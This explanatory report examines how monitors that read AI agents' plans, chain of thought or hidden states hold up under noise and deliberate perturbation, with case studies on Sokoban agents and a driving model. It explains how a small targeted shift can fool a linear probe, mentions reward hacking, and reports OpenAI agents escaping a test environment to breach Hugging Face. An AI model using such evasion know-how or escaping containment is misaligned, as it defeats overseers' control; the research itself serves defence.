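# How well monitors that read an AI agent's plans withstand noisy or altered inputs

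## What these monitors read and what counts as a perturbation

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as moving pieces in a game, steering a car, or opening files and running commands on a computer. Many agents work out a plan before they act. The plan may be a series of moves that a game-playing program simulates, reasoning that a language model writes out step by step, or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. A monitor is a separate system that reads the agent's plan or its actions and raises an alarm when they look unsafe.

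*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, lists three ways a developer can respond to a monitor's alarm: block the response, replace it with a safer action, or review it in more depth. How much a monitor can achieve also depends on the agent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out.

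Monitors face messier inputs in use than in the laboratory. Cameras pick up noise, people mistype, and someone who wants the agent to misbehave may word their instructions to get past the monitor. If small changes like these can stop a monitor from raising an alarm, it protects against much less than its test scores suggest.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) describes a monitor that works on an agent's simulated moves. In its motivating example, a self-driving car is about to run a red light to shorten the trip. The car's planner has a world model, a learned simulator in which it tries out sequences of moves before picking one. A second neural network, the predictor, receives the current situation and those simulated moves, and estimates the probability that an event such as running the light will happen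 within a set number of steps. If the estimate is high enough, a safety system or a person can intervene before the car reaches the junction.

The simulated moves make the agent's actions much easier to predict. With MuZero, an algorithm that searches through simulated moves before each real one, the predictor named all of the next five actions correctly in 40% of cases when given only the current state and action, and in 87% when also given the plan. The plan doesn't guarantee what MuZero will do, because MuZero searches again at every step and can abandon moves it favoured a step earlier.

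The second kind of monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning. Suppose an assistant that pays household bills opens a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to send money elsewhere. Before acting, the assistant writes a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Korbak and colleagues give an example of what models write in such cases: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The monitor reads that line and holds the payment. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language model monitors as common by now; they may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

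An agent's text can reveal its plan partly because of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier language models. Within one pass through the network, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as text and reading it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks the model doesn't have to write anything, so the monitor depends on the model's habit of thinking aloud. Korbak and colleagues argue that some reasoning must appear on hard tasks, but that the incriminating part may be missing from it. Taylor and colleagues also report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

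The third kind of monitor reads the model's hidden states instead of its text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise something, such as deception, from these vectors. For example, a coding assistant that is supposed to repair a program until it passes its tests might instead write the expected answers into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model gets the reward without doing the task. The text around the code may look normal, but the hidden states may still contain signs of the hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a company's report on its own probes, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect in real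 time.

The simplest probe is linear, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a network of three neurons. A researcher makes the network process many mentions of cats, averages the activations, and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). That vector is a direction in a three-dimensional space, and the probe uses a weighted sum to measure how far a new hidden state points along it. A state of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70, while a state of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe detects a cat only in the first state. A probe for harmful plans works the same way with thousands of numbers, and usually learns its weights from labelled examples. Its designer also has to choose a readout position, the token or tokens whose hidden states the probe reads.

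Probes take less compute than language-model readers, so developers combine the two. OpenAI described such a system on October 29, 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes first screen the agent's internal activity, using a setting that accepts some false alarms in order to catch more. A language model then examines the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they let through.

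Other monitors don't read plans. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, read the hidden states that a user's request produces, so they assess the request rather than what the model plans to do with it.

### Why developers read plans

The main advantage of reading an agent's plans is that a monitor can raise an alarm before the agent acts. A monitor that reads only actions has to wait for an action, and by then, for example, money may have left an account. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which calls for monitoring an agent's chain of thought for signs of unsafe plans well before the agent acts. Reading the chain of thought also improves detection. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper published by OpenAI, found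 that in practical settings, monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that read only actions.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on to estimate how much warning they would have given. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left the test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction, and no independent validation has been published. The monitors read both tool use and reasoning, so reading plans may not account for the whole 30 hours.

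### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation is a change to a monitor's input that should leave the correct verdict unchanged. A change can enter in three places, and whether it meets that condition depends largely on which one.

It can enter through the agent's own input. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) is a toolkit for testing agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen. Its robustness tests start from 1,000 randomly chosen screenshots. On the visual side they mask parts of the image, zoom in, or add Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) at several intensities. On the textual side they feed the agent conflicting information about its state, false or irrelevant memories, or a list of steps in scrambled order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) sorts disturbances by their source:

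- faults in the infrastructure, such as a tool that times out or returns a malformed response;
- changes in the environment that keep the meaning, such as a different date format or the same database columns in a new order;
- rewordings of the instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

A robust agent should do about equally well under all of them. Many agents do not, and then the plan itself comes out different.

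A perturbation can also enter after the agent has formed its plan. In a corporate finance example from *AgentPerturb* (2026), an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The earlier conversation contained a plan for the calculation: subtract the multiple paid for the target from the buyer's own trading multiple, then multiply by the target's earnings. The experimenters deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from this plan, but it still appeared in two places in slides the agent could open. The request also included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which the agent dismissed as irrelevant. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and confidently reported 2,097, with no sign of a problem. It had reasoned correctly in the run where the plan was left intact.

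Finally, a perturbation can change the monitor's input without affecting the agent. Someone might reword the agent's reasoning before the monitor receives it, append a comment to it, or add noise to the hidden states that a probe reads. This is the cleanest test because the agent behaves the same way in both runs, so any change in the verdict is a failure of the monitor.

With the other two entry points, a changed verdict may be correct. Suppose dirt on the camera makes the car's vision system mistake a red light for a green one, and the planner now intends to drive through. A monitor that raised no alarm before is correct to raise one now, because the plan has become dangerous. If the dirt leaves the plan unchanged and the alarm sounds anyway, the monitor has failed. Let *x* be the original case, *x′* the perturbed one, *D* the danger actually present and *M* the monitor's verdict. It is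 fair to require *M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*) only where *D*(*x′*) = *D*(*x*).

An experimenter who perturbs the agent's input therefore has to run the agent again and label the new plan. Without those labels, a drop in the alarm rate under noise could mean that the monitor got worse or that the agent produced fewer dangerous plans. Counting only changed verdicts also makes a monitor look unstable when its verdicts correctly change with the plans.

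In deployed systems the entry points also overlap. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's language-model reviewer works with the same context that the agent had when it acted. A misleading sentence in that context may therefore mislead both. Probes always have this overlap because they read the model's hidden states, which depend on everything in the input. Even a single typing error changes the hidden states from which the model builds its plan, so an experiment cannot perturb the model's input without also perturbing the probe's.

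### Chance, adversaries and limits on size

Perturbations also differ in who or what chooses them. A random perturbation comes from a process that does not depend on the monitor, such as sensor noise, typing errors or a delayed message. An adversarial perturbation is one chosen to make the system fail, and an adaptive attacker chooses it using knowledge of the defence. This distinction affects how to interpret test results, because a defence that stops attacks designed for another system may fail against an attack designed for the system it protects. Korbak and colleagues note that most of the risk may come from an adversary trying to evade monitoring, which could be a human attacker or the agent itself. They suggest that evaluations may need a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguard.

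A deliberately chosen perturbation can change a monitor's score far more than a random one of the same size, as a linear probe shows. Let *w* be the probe's weight vector, and let a perturbation shift the hidden state by a vector *δ* of length *ε*. The score then changes by the weighted sum *w* · *δ*. If *δ* points straight along *w*, the change is at its maximum, *ε*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. If *δ* points in a random direction in a space of *d* dimensions, nearly all of it is at right angles to *w*, and the typical change is only *ε*‖*w*‖/√*d*. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives √*d* = 64, so the worst shift moves the score 64 times as far as a typical random shift of the same length. Someone who can only edit text cannot control the hidden states freely, so 64 is the extreme case. But the calculation explains how a probe can pass every test with random noise and still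 fail under a small shift in a particular direction. It also suggests some caution about using noise-augmented training (training a monitor on randomly perturbed copies of examples with their labels kept) to defend against an adversary.

Any such comparison needs a limit on the size of the change, since a large enough change turns one input into another. For images and hidden states, the limit is a distance. Researchers may cap the change to each number (in image research, a common cap is 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale) or the total length of the change, ‖*δ*‖, as in the calculation above. For Gaussian noise, they state the standard deviation, which sets the typical size of a change but not a maximum.

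Text has no equally natural measure of how large a change is. The number of characters or words that differ is a poor guide to meaning. "End my plan" means the same thing as "cancel my subscription" but shares only one word with it, while adding the single word "not" can reverse an instruction. Experiments on text therefore often drop the numerical limit and require instead that the meaning stay the same, as judged by a person or another model. That judgement can be wrong, and every error affects the monitor's measured robustness.

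Distribution shift occurs when a monitor is used on a different kind of data from the data it was trained on. It differs from perturbation, which slightly alters an existing input. For example, if developers train a probe on short questions and then use it on long coding sessions, the sessions are not altered copies of earlier inputs. Both problems can lower a monitor's scores, but they have different remedies.

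### Measuring what a monitor loses

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the matching FPR.

For this reason researchers often report TPR at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, then count the harmful cases it catches. Even 1% is a lot in practice. If an agent handles 100,000 harmless tasks a day and 10 harmful ones, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside 9 or 10 real ones. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security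 operations centres report burnout. The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high rate can still be useful where the model can easily produce another answer.

Monitors also need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, since otherwise one could appear better merely because it raised more alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with the model's own refusals in this way. Its linear probes caught between about 25% and 48% of harmful cases, depending on the readout position and the training data. Their catch rate ranged from 7 percentage points below that of the refusals to 10 points above.

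The AUC (area under the curve) measures a monitor's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It is a convenient summary, but it can hide a serious loss in performance.

For example, the scores of harmless cases might follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful cases a bell curve of the same width centred on 4. A threshold of 2.33 would then flag only 1% of harmless cases. Because this threshold is 1.67 below the centre of the harmful curve, it would flag about 95% of harmful cases, which is the TPR at 1% FPR. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores follows a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard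 deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the AUC is about 0.998.

Suppose a perturbation lowers every harmful score by 1, so that the harmful curve is centred on 3. The threshold stays at 2.33, now only 0.67 below the centre. TPR falls to about 75%, so the monitor misses one harmful case in four instead of one in twenty. Yet the AUC falls only to 0.983, a drop many readers would overlook. The AUC depends mostly on pairs of harmful and harmless cases whose scores are so far apart that a shift of 1 does not change their order. It gives little weight to the region near the threshold, where the newly missed cases are.

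A different shift can increase false positives without changing the AUC. If a perturbation raises every score by 1, the harmful and harmless cases keep their order, so the AUC stays at 0.998. But at the old threshold, the monitor now flags about 9% of harmless cases.

| Centre of harmless scores | Centre of harmful scores | FPR at threshold 2.33 | TPR at threshold 2.33 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
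| 0 | 4 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| 1 | 5 | 9% | 99.6% | 0.998 |

Real probes have a related problem, since a stable AUC across models does not show how well a probe's threshold will work on new prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when the researchers moved them from a base model to two successors, even though the relevant direction in the hidden states had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

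The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the input is perturbed. It can reveal instability that averages out in the other rates. Suppose a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 harmful cases. Under a perturbation, it misses 30 of those but catches 30 of the 50 it had missed before. The catch rate is 95% both times, but 60 verdicts have changed, a flip rate of 6%. The perturbation may not have caused all of those flips, because a language model can give different verdicts on identical text. The baseline therefore has to be the flip rate on unchanged input, called the noise floor. A low flip rate also doesn't show that a monitor is good, since one that never raises an alarm has a flip rate of zero.

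## Puzzle-playing agents whose model of the world is wrong

When an agent plans by trying out moves in a learned world model, the model's errors carry over into its plans. If a self-driving car's model underestimates the braking distance, the plan may end at the stop line while the car ends up in the junction. A monitor that reads the plan would then find only a safe stop. In 2024 Chung and colleagues tested how much such faults impair a monitor, using agents that play a puzzle game. The agents are much smaller than today's language models, but the researchers could choose exactly which faults to introduce.

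The agent plays Sokoban, in which it moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A good player therefore has to look ahead. Most levels have several solutions, so an observer can't predict the agent's moves just by solving the level.

### Four agents and what the predictor received

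MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by simulating moves in a world model. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure that here runs 100 simulations per move and counts how often it visits each line of play. Thinker learns how to search. Its algorithm (*Thinker*, 2023) adds actions that let the agent interact with its learned model, so the agent chooses which moves to simulate.

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network, so it carries hidden states from one step to the next, and it processes each position several times before it moves. It has no world model and no built-in search, but it behaves like a planner in some respects. For example, it solves more levels if it gets extra processing time before its first move. Chung and colleagues class it as an implicit planner. IMPALA, the comparison agent, also has no world model, and it doesn't behave like a planner.

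For each agent the researchers trained a separate predictor. It learned from between 1,000 and 50,000 transitions (single moves, with the positions before and after) and faced 10,000 others in the test. It always received the current board and the agent's current action. To these the researchers added something from inside the agent:

| Agent | Planning | Extra input for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
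| MuZero | Explicit, with a fixed search | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit, with a learned search | All simulated lines of play and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | Implicit | The hidden states from each round of processing |
| IMPALA | None | The output of the last convolutional layer |

The predictor's task was either to name the agent's next five actions in order or to estimate the probability that the agent would stand on a particular tile within five steps. This tile was blue but otherwise worked like any other empty tile, and it had no effect on the agent's reward.

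On the action task, MuZero's plan produced the rise from 40% to 87% described earlier. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%, since 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.40 and 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.87. Thinker's plans helped about as much. DRC's hidden states and IMPALA's layer output gave moderate gains.

The tile task separated the agents more sharply. Plans from MuZero and Thinker improved the predictions a great deal, while the inner states of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve them at all. Chung and colleagues suspect that these two agents ignore the tile because it doesn't affect their reward. The world models include it because the researchers trained them to reproduce the whole board. A developer can therefore make an explicit planner's simulations show things the agent has no reason to track, which could help if the reward leaves out something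 people care about.

### Reading the plan or simulating the agent

A monitor can also run a copy of the agent in a simulator for a few steps and record what the copy does, which doesn't require access to the agent's inner states. In slides on the study, Chung and colleagues compare plan reading to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial environment and watching it.

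For DRC and IMPALA, the simulation ran in a world model that was trained alongside each agent but that the agent never used. The predictors received the five simulated steps as extra input, and they did better than the predictors that read the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model copied the game almost perfectly, and the agents always chose their most probable action, so the simulated steps nearly matched what the agents did in the real game.

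A simulator this good may be unattainable elsewhere. It has to produce the same kind of input that the agent normally receives, which for a car means camera images. The researchers therefore made an accurate world model hard to learn, in three separate ways, and looked at what the faulty models predicted after five moves upwards:

| Setting | Change | Example of the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | A quarter as many channels in the recurrent part (32 instead of 128) | A box passes through a wall, and the blue tile is missing |
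| Random dynamics | The game replaces 25% of the agent's actions with no action | The agent's character gradually fades from the board |
| Displaced character | The board shows the character at a random position within one step of the true one | The character disappears |

On the action task, plan reading generally lost less accuracy than simulation did. On the tile task the results were mixed, with plan reading ahead in some cases and simulation in others. Chung and colleagues plot the losses rather than list them as numbers. Their axis for accuracy extends to a loss of 60 percentage points. For the tile task it extends to a loss of 1.0 in F1, which is the whole range of that score, so some of the losses were probably severe. (F1 combines precision *P*, the share of predicted events that happen, with recall *R*, the share of events that the predictor catches, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).)

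### Why plan reading held up better on actions

An agent can plan well without an accurate picture of the future. If MuZero's search has good estimates of rewards and of how promising each position is, it can choose sensible moves even when the simulated board is wrong. Simulating an agent depends much more on accurate boards. A copy of DRC in a faulty simulator encounters boards unlike any it saw in training, such as one missing its own character, and may behave quite differently there than in the real game. According to the slides, MuZero and Thinker can also adapt to a faulty model because they plan with it, while DRC and IMPALA were not trained with one.

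A plan made with a faulty world model can still reveal the agent's next actions, even when it gets their results wrong. Suppose the small world model shows a box passing through a wall, and MuZero plans to push the box that way. A monitor that reads the plan will correctly predict the push, because MuZero will try it. But neither the box nor the agent will move, so the monitor will be wrong about where they end up. Chung and colleagues similarly conjecture that the results on the tile are mixed because the faulty model often gets the event wrong, and knowing the agent's next actions doesn't correct that. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the outcomes people most want to prevent are usually events, such as collisions.

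The losses overstate how much the monitors got worse. With random dynamics, the agent's next five actions depend on whether the current move and the four after it take effect. If the game discards each move independently with probability 0.25, all five take effect with probability 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24. In the other 76% of cases, the agent is not where it planned to be and may choose different actions, and no monitor could have predicted which moves the game would discard. The displaced character causes a similar problem because the agent responds to positions that the game draws at random, and all four agents played badly in that setting.

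The small-model setting is a cleaner test for simulation because DRC and IMPALA don't use the world model to play, and they solved about as many levels as before. Only the monitor's simulator got worse, which accounts for the whole drop in the monitor's performance. For MuZero and Thinker, the same change also damaged the planner, so the predictor had different plans to read.

The comparison also confounds the method with the agent. Chung and colleagues tested plan reading under faulty models only on MuZero and Thinker, and simulation only on DRC and IMPALA. This was partly practical, because MuZero plans at every step, so simulating five steps would need a world model that can look ten steps ahead. But MuZero and Thinker may be easier to predict when the world model is faulty. Running both methods on DRC would have helped to settle this. In the small-model setting, a predictor that read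 DRC's hidden states would have lost no accuracy, since the world model plays no part in producing them. The researchers also trained only one agent per algorithm in each faulty setting, against three with the accurate model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gaps.

Each predictor also learned from an agent that already had the fault, because Chung and colleagues repeated the whole experiment in each setting. A deployed monitor may not have that advantage. The researchers didn't test predictors trained on a sound world model against a faulty one, or try noise-augmented training as a remedy. They also didn't choose the faults to mislead the monitor, as an adaptive attacker would. The study covers one game and reports no false-positive rates, although the researchers warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do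 anything wrong.

### Where an implicit planner keeps its plan

DRC's hidden states may have produced a moderate gain because they contain a plan, or only because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues did not determine which. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found good evidence of a plan, in a form that a monitor could easily miss.

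DRC has three layers, and at each layer it holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read, from the numbers at a single square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square and the direction from which it would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". Together the answers form a map of arrows that usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets.

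Such a map differs from a list of actions. Suppose the agent stands to the left of a box and plans to push it two squares to the right and then one square down. The agent has to walk around the box before pushing it down, so its actions are right, right, up, right, down. The map of box pushes contains only three arrows: right on the box's first square, right on the second and down on the third. The walk around the box appears in the separate map of the agent's own steps. Neither map shows when a move will happen. An arrow on the blue tile would show that the agent will step there at some point before the level ends, but to predict whether this will happen within five steps, a monitor would have to trace the path from the agent's position and count the steps.

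Probes on the middle layer's hidden state predicted box pushes in the four directions with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. Probes given a three-by-three patch of the board scored only 0.40 to 0.42, so most of this information came from DRC's own processing. Giving the hidden-state probes a patch of the same size raised their scores in that layer by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the plan for a square is stored mostly at that square.

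Bush and colleagues also showed that DRC acts on these states. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the hidden states to make the agent prefer the long route. Adding the vectors in the last layer worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

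A monitor for DRC would have to read the right layer at the right moment. For upward pushes, the F1 score was 0.80 in the first layer, 0.91 in the second and 0.88 in the third. The plan also changes during processing. When the researchers made DRC stand still for five steps, the plan the probes read became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of processing. In some levels, DRC began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. A monitor that read the first version might flag a route the agent was about to drop.

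Chung and colleagues' predictor failed on the blue tile even though it received the board, which shows where the tile is, as well as DRC's hidden states. If those states contained a map of the agent's path, as these findings suggest they might, the predictor had the information it needed but didn't learn to extract it from 50,000 examples. However, Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million transitions, ten times as many as Chung and colleagues used, and its representation of the plan was still somewhat weaker after 50 million than at the end. Chung and colleagues' agent may therefore have had a vaguer plan.

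Probes may not be necessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected each of the 96 channels in a network of the same design. A channel is one of the 32 numbers at a layer, taken across the whole board. They found 59 channels that store paths and can be read directly. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Short-term path channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones hold later moves. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has gone. A monitor that read only the short-term channels would miss the later push.

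Taufeeque and colleagues also found that earlier probes on this network had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The researchers tried to change the agent's next action through the path channels for its own movement and succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using a probe. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. A probe that relies on a correlation can predict well on ordinary levels but fail when an altered input breaks the correlation, even if the network still stores the plan in the same way. Reading the right channels should avoid this, though nobody has tested either method on perturbed boards. The researchers had to inspect the entire network by hand to find those channels, and 21 of the 96 channels remained unexplained. It also helped that DRC's hidden states line up with the squares of the board, an advantage that probes on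 language models don't have.

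## A driving model's explanations under camera noise

The Sokoban agents planned badly because the researchers had damaged their models of the world. A driving agent can also plan badly when its cameras give it a poor picture of the road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested whether such an agent's explanations reveal the problem. They added noise, fog and lighting changes to recorded camera images, and checked whether the agent's explanations and path changed together.

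### From camera images to words and a path

The study covers a single model, Alpamayo R1, made by the chip company NVIDIA, where both researchers work. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces text and a movement. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It then writes a "Chain of Causation", a short explanation that links a driving decision to its cause, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane". A separate decoder then produces the path as 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. The decoder uses the explanation but also has access to what the model extracted from the images, so the path doesn't have to match the explanation.

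Priyadershi and Frtunikj took 1,996 clips from the validation part of a public NVIDIA dataset of real drives. They ran the model on each clip once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations, for 15,968 comparisons. Four perturbations were Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The other four were darkening, brightening, light haze and dense fog. None of the eight was adversarial. They never used the model's paths to steer a car, even in simulation, so they couldn't count collisions.

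### What sets off the alarm

The alarm compares only the model's written explanations for the clean and perturbed images, and sounds if even one word differs. A less strict measure of similarity could miss dangerous changes. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" score above 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of sentence similarity, although the second omits the car ahead. The strict rule could react to harmless rewording, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed explanations involved a different action word or a different reference to an object.

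Priyadershi and Frtunikj call a case unsafe if the path on perturbed images deviates from the path on clean images by more than 5 metres. The deviation is √(*d*₁² + … + *d*₆₄²), where *d*ₜ is the distance between the two paths at waypoint *t*, so it adds up differences along the whole path. A constant shift of *d* gives a deviation of 8*d*, so a shift of 63 centimetres is enough to count as unsafe. Even on clean images, the model's path is on average 2 metres from the one the car took. Under this formula, many paths with a 5-metre deviation would stay within the lane, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe such a deviation as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

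The label also doesn't depend on whether the new path is worse. A car that slows down sensibly in fog can be labelled unsafe. With darkened images, 51.7% of clips exceeded the 5-metre limit, but the average distance from the recorded drive grew by only 5 centimetres. The study therefore measures how well changed words indicate a changed path, and provides weaker evidence about danger.

Changes in the model's explanation are strongly linked to changes in its planned path. The path deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Some of this gap may come from how the model uses random numbers. It picks its words partly at random, and its decoder starts from random noise. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, so identical images always gave identical outputs. But if the text and the path draw on the same stream of random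 numbers, an explanation that is one word longer leaves the decoder with different numbers, which alone may move the path. Rerunning the clean images with other seeds would show how large this effect is, but the paper reports no such test.

### Detection at each noise level

| Noise level | Explanation changed | Unsafe cases | Recall | FPR | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.818 | 0.873 |
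| 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.834 | 0.744 |
| 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.838 | 0.717 |
| 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.849 | 0.681 |

The alarm works best under mild noise. Results for fog and lighting fall within the same range, from an AUC of 0.864 in light haze to 0.749 in dense fog.

Recall drops sharply between noise 10 and noise 30, then rises slightly because heavier noise changes more explanations of every kind, so the alarm sounds more often in both unsafe and harmless cases. The alarm still gets worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between recall and FPR shrinks at every step, from 74.6 percentage points to 48.8, 43.5 and 36.2.

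The AUC column adds no information beyond recall and FPR. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they computed AUC from a graded measure of word overlap, but every published value equals (1 + recall − FPR) / 2 to within rounding, which is the AUC of a yes-or-no alarm. Such an alarm has no threshold to adjust, so nobody can lower its FPR to 1% and see what it still catches. Even the 4.1% FPR at noise 10 is high for a car that plans ten times a second. It would mean a false alarm every 2.4 seconds on average, although the alarms would probably come in clusters because neighbouring plans are similar.

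Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, stays at 0.79 or above in all eight conditions. The paper concludes that the monitor is reliable when it does sound. The counts at noise 70, worked out from the published rates, show why that is less reassuring than it seems:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 892 | 517 | 1,409 |
| Not unsafe | 159 | 428 | 587 |
| Total | 1,051 | 945 | 1,996 |

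Precision at noise 70 is 85%, because 892 of the 1,051 alarms were correct. It doesn't count the 517 unsafe cases the monitor missed. It is also high because 71% of cases were unsafe, so random alarms would have been right that often. The 82% precision at noise 10 is a much better result, because only 19% of cases there were unsafe. If only 1% of cases were unsafe, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 16% at noise 10 and 2% at noise 70.

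The absence of an alarm also becomes less informative as noise increases. Of the clips without an alarm, about 5% were unsafe at noise 10 and 55% at noise 70.

### Fluent explanations for a path that has moved

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" when given clean images. When given noisy images, it wrote "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The second sentence is as fluent and confident as the first, so a reader who saw only that one would have no reason to doubt it. The alarm goes off in this case because the wording changed, but it misses cases where the path shifts and the explanation stays the same. When the explanation was unchanged at noise 70, the path deviated by 8.6 metres on average, twice the average across all conditions.

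Priyadershi and Frtunikj hypothesise that noise affects the two parts of the model differently, but they didn't examine its hidden states to test this. In their account, when noise drowns out the visual information, the language part can fall back on sentences that were common in its training, such as one about keeping a distance from the car ahead. The path decoder has no such fallback and depends more directly on the damaged visual features, so the path goes wrong while the text stays plausible. The paths did not fail generally, as their average distance from the recorded drive rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres.

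Work on other models makes the first half of the hypothesis plausible. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models driving questions and found that they often gave plausible answers when the images were badly degraded or missing. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, gave six openly available models a blank image and still got confident driving decisions. These models answered questions and didn't plan a path, so the results are evidence only about the text.

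Alpamayo R1's explanation and path are only loosely connected on clean images too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the decision in the model's explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the decoder produce a new path. Beyond the effect of rewording alone, this moved the path by 0.48 metres on average, compared with 3.24 metres when they blanked the cameras. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the explanation in a driving simulator affected Alpamayo R1 three to five times less than its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

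Manalu and colleagues also report that the path ended on the side the explanation named in only 59 of 121 scenes, no better than chance. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of where it was heading.

If the words have little influence on the path, the strong link between them in *Lost in Fog* probably comes mostly from the images, which affect both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link a correlation and note that neither part has to control the other. A monitor can still use such a correlation, but only when the image damage shows up in the words as well as the path, which often doesn't happen under heavy noise.

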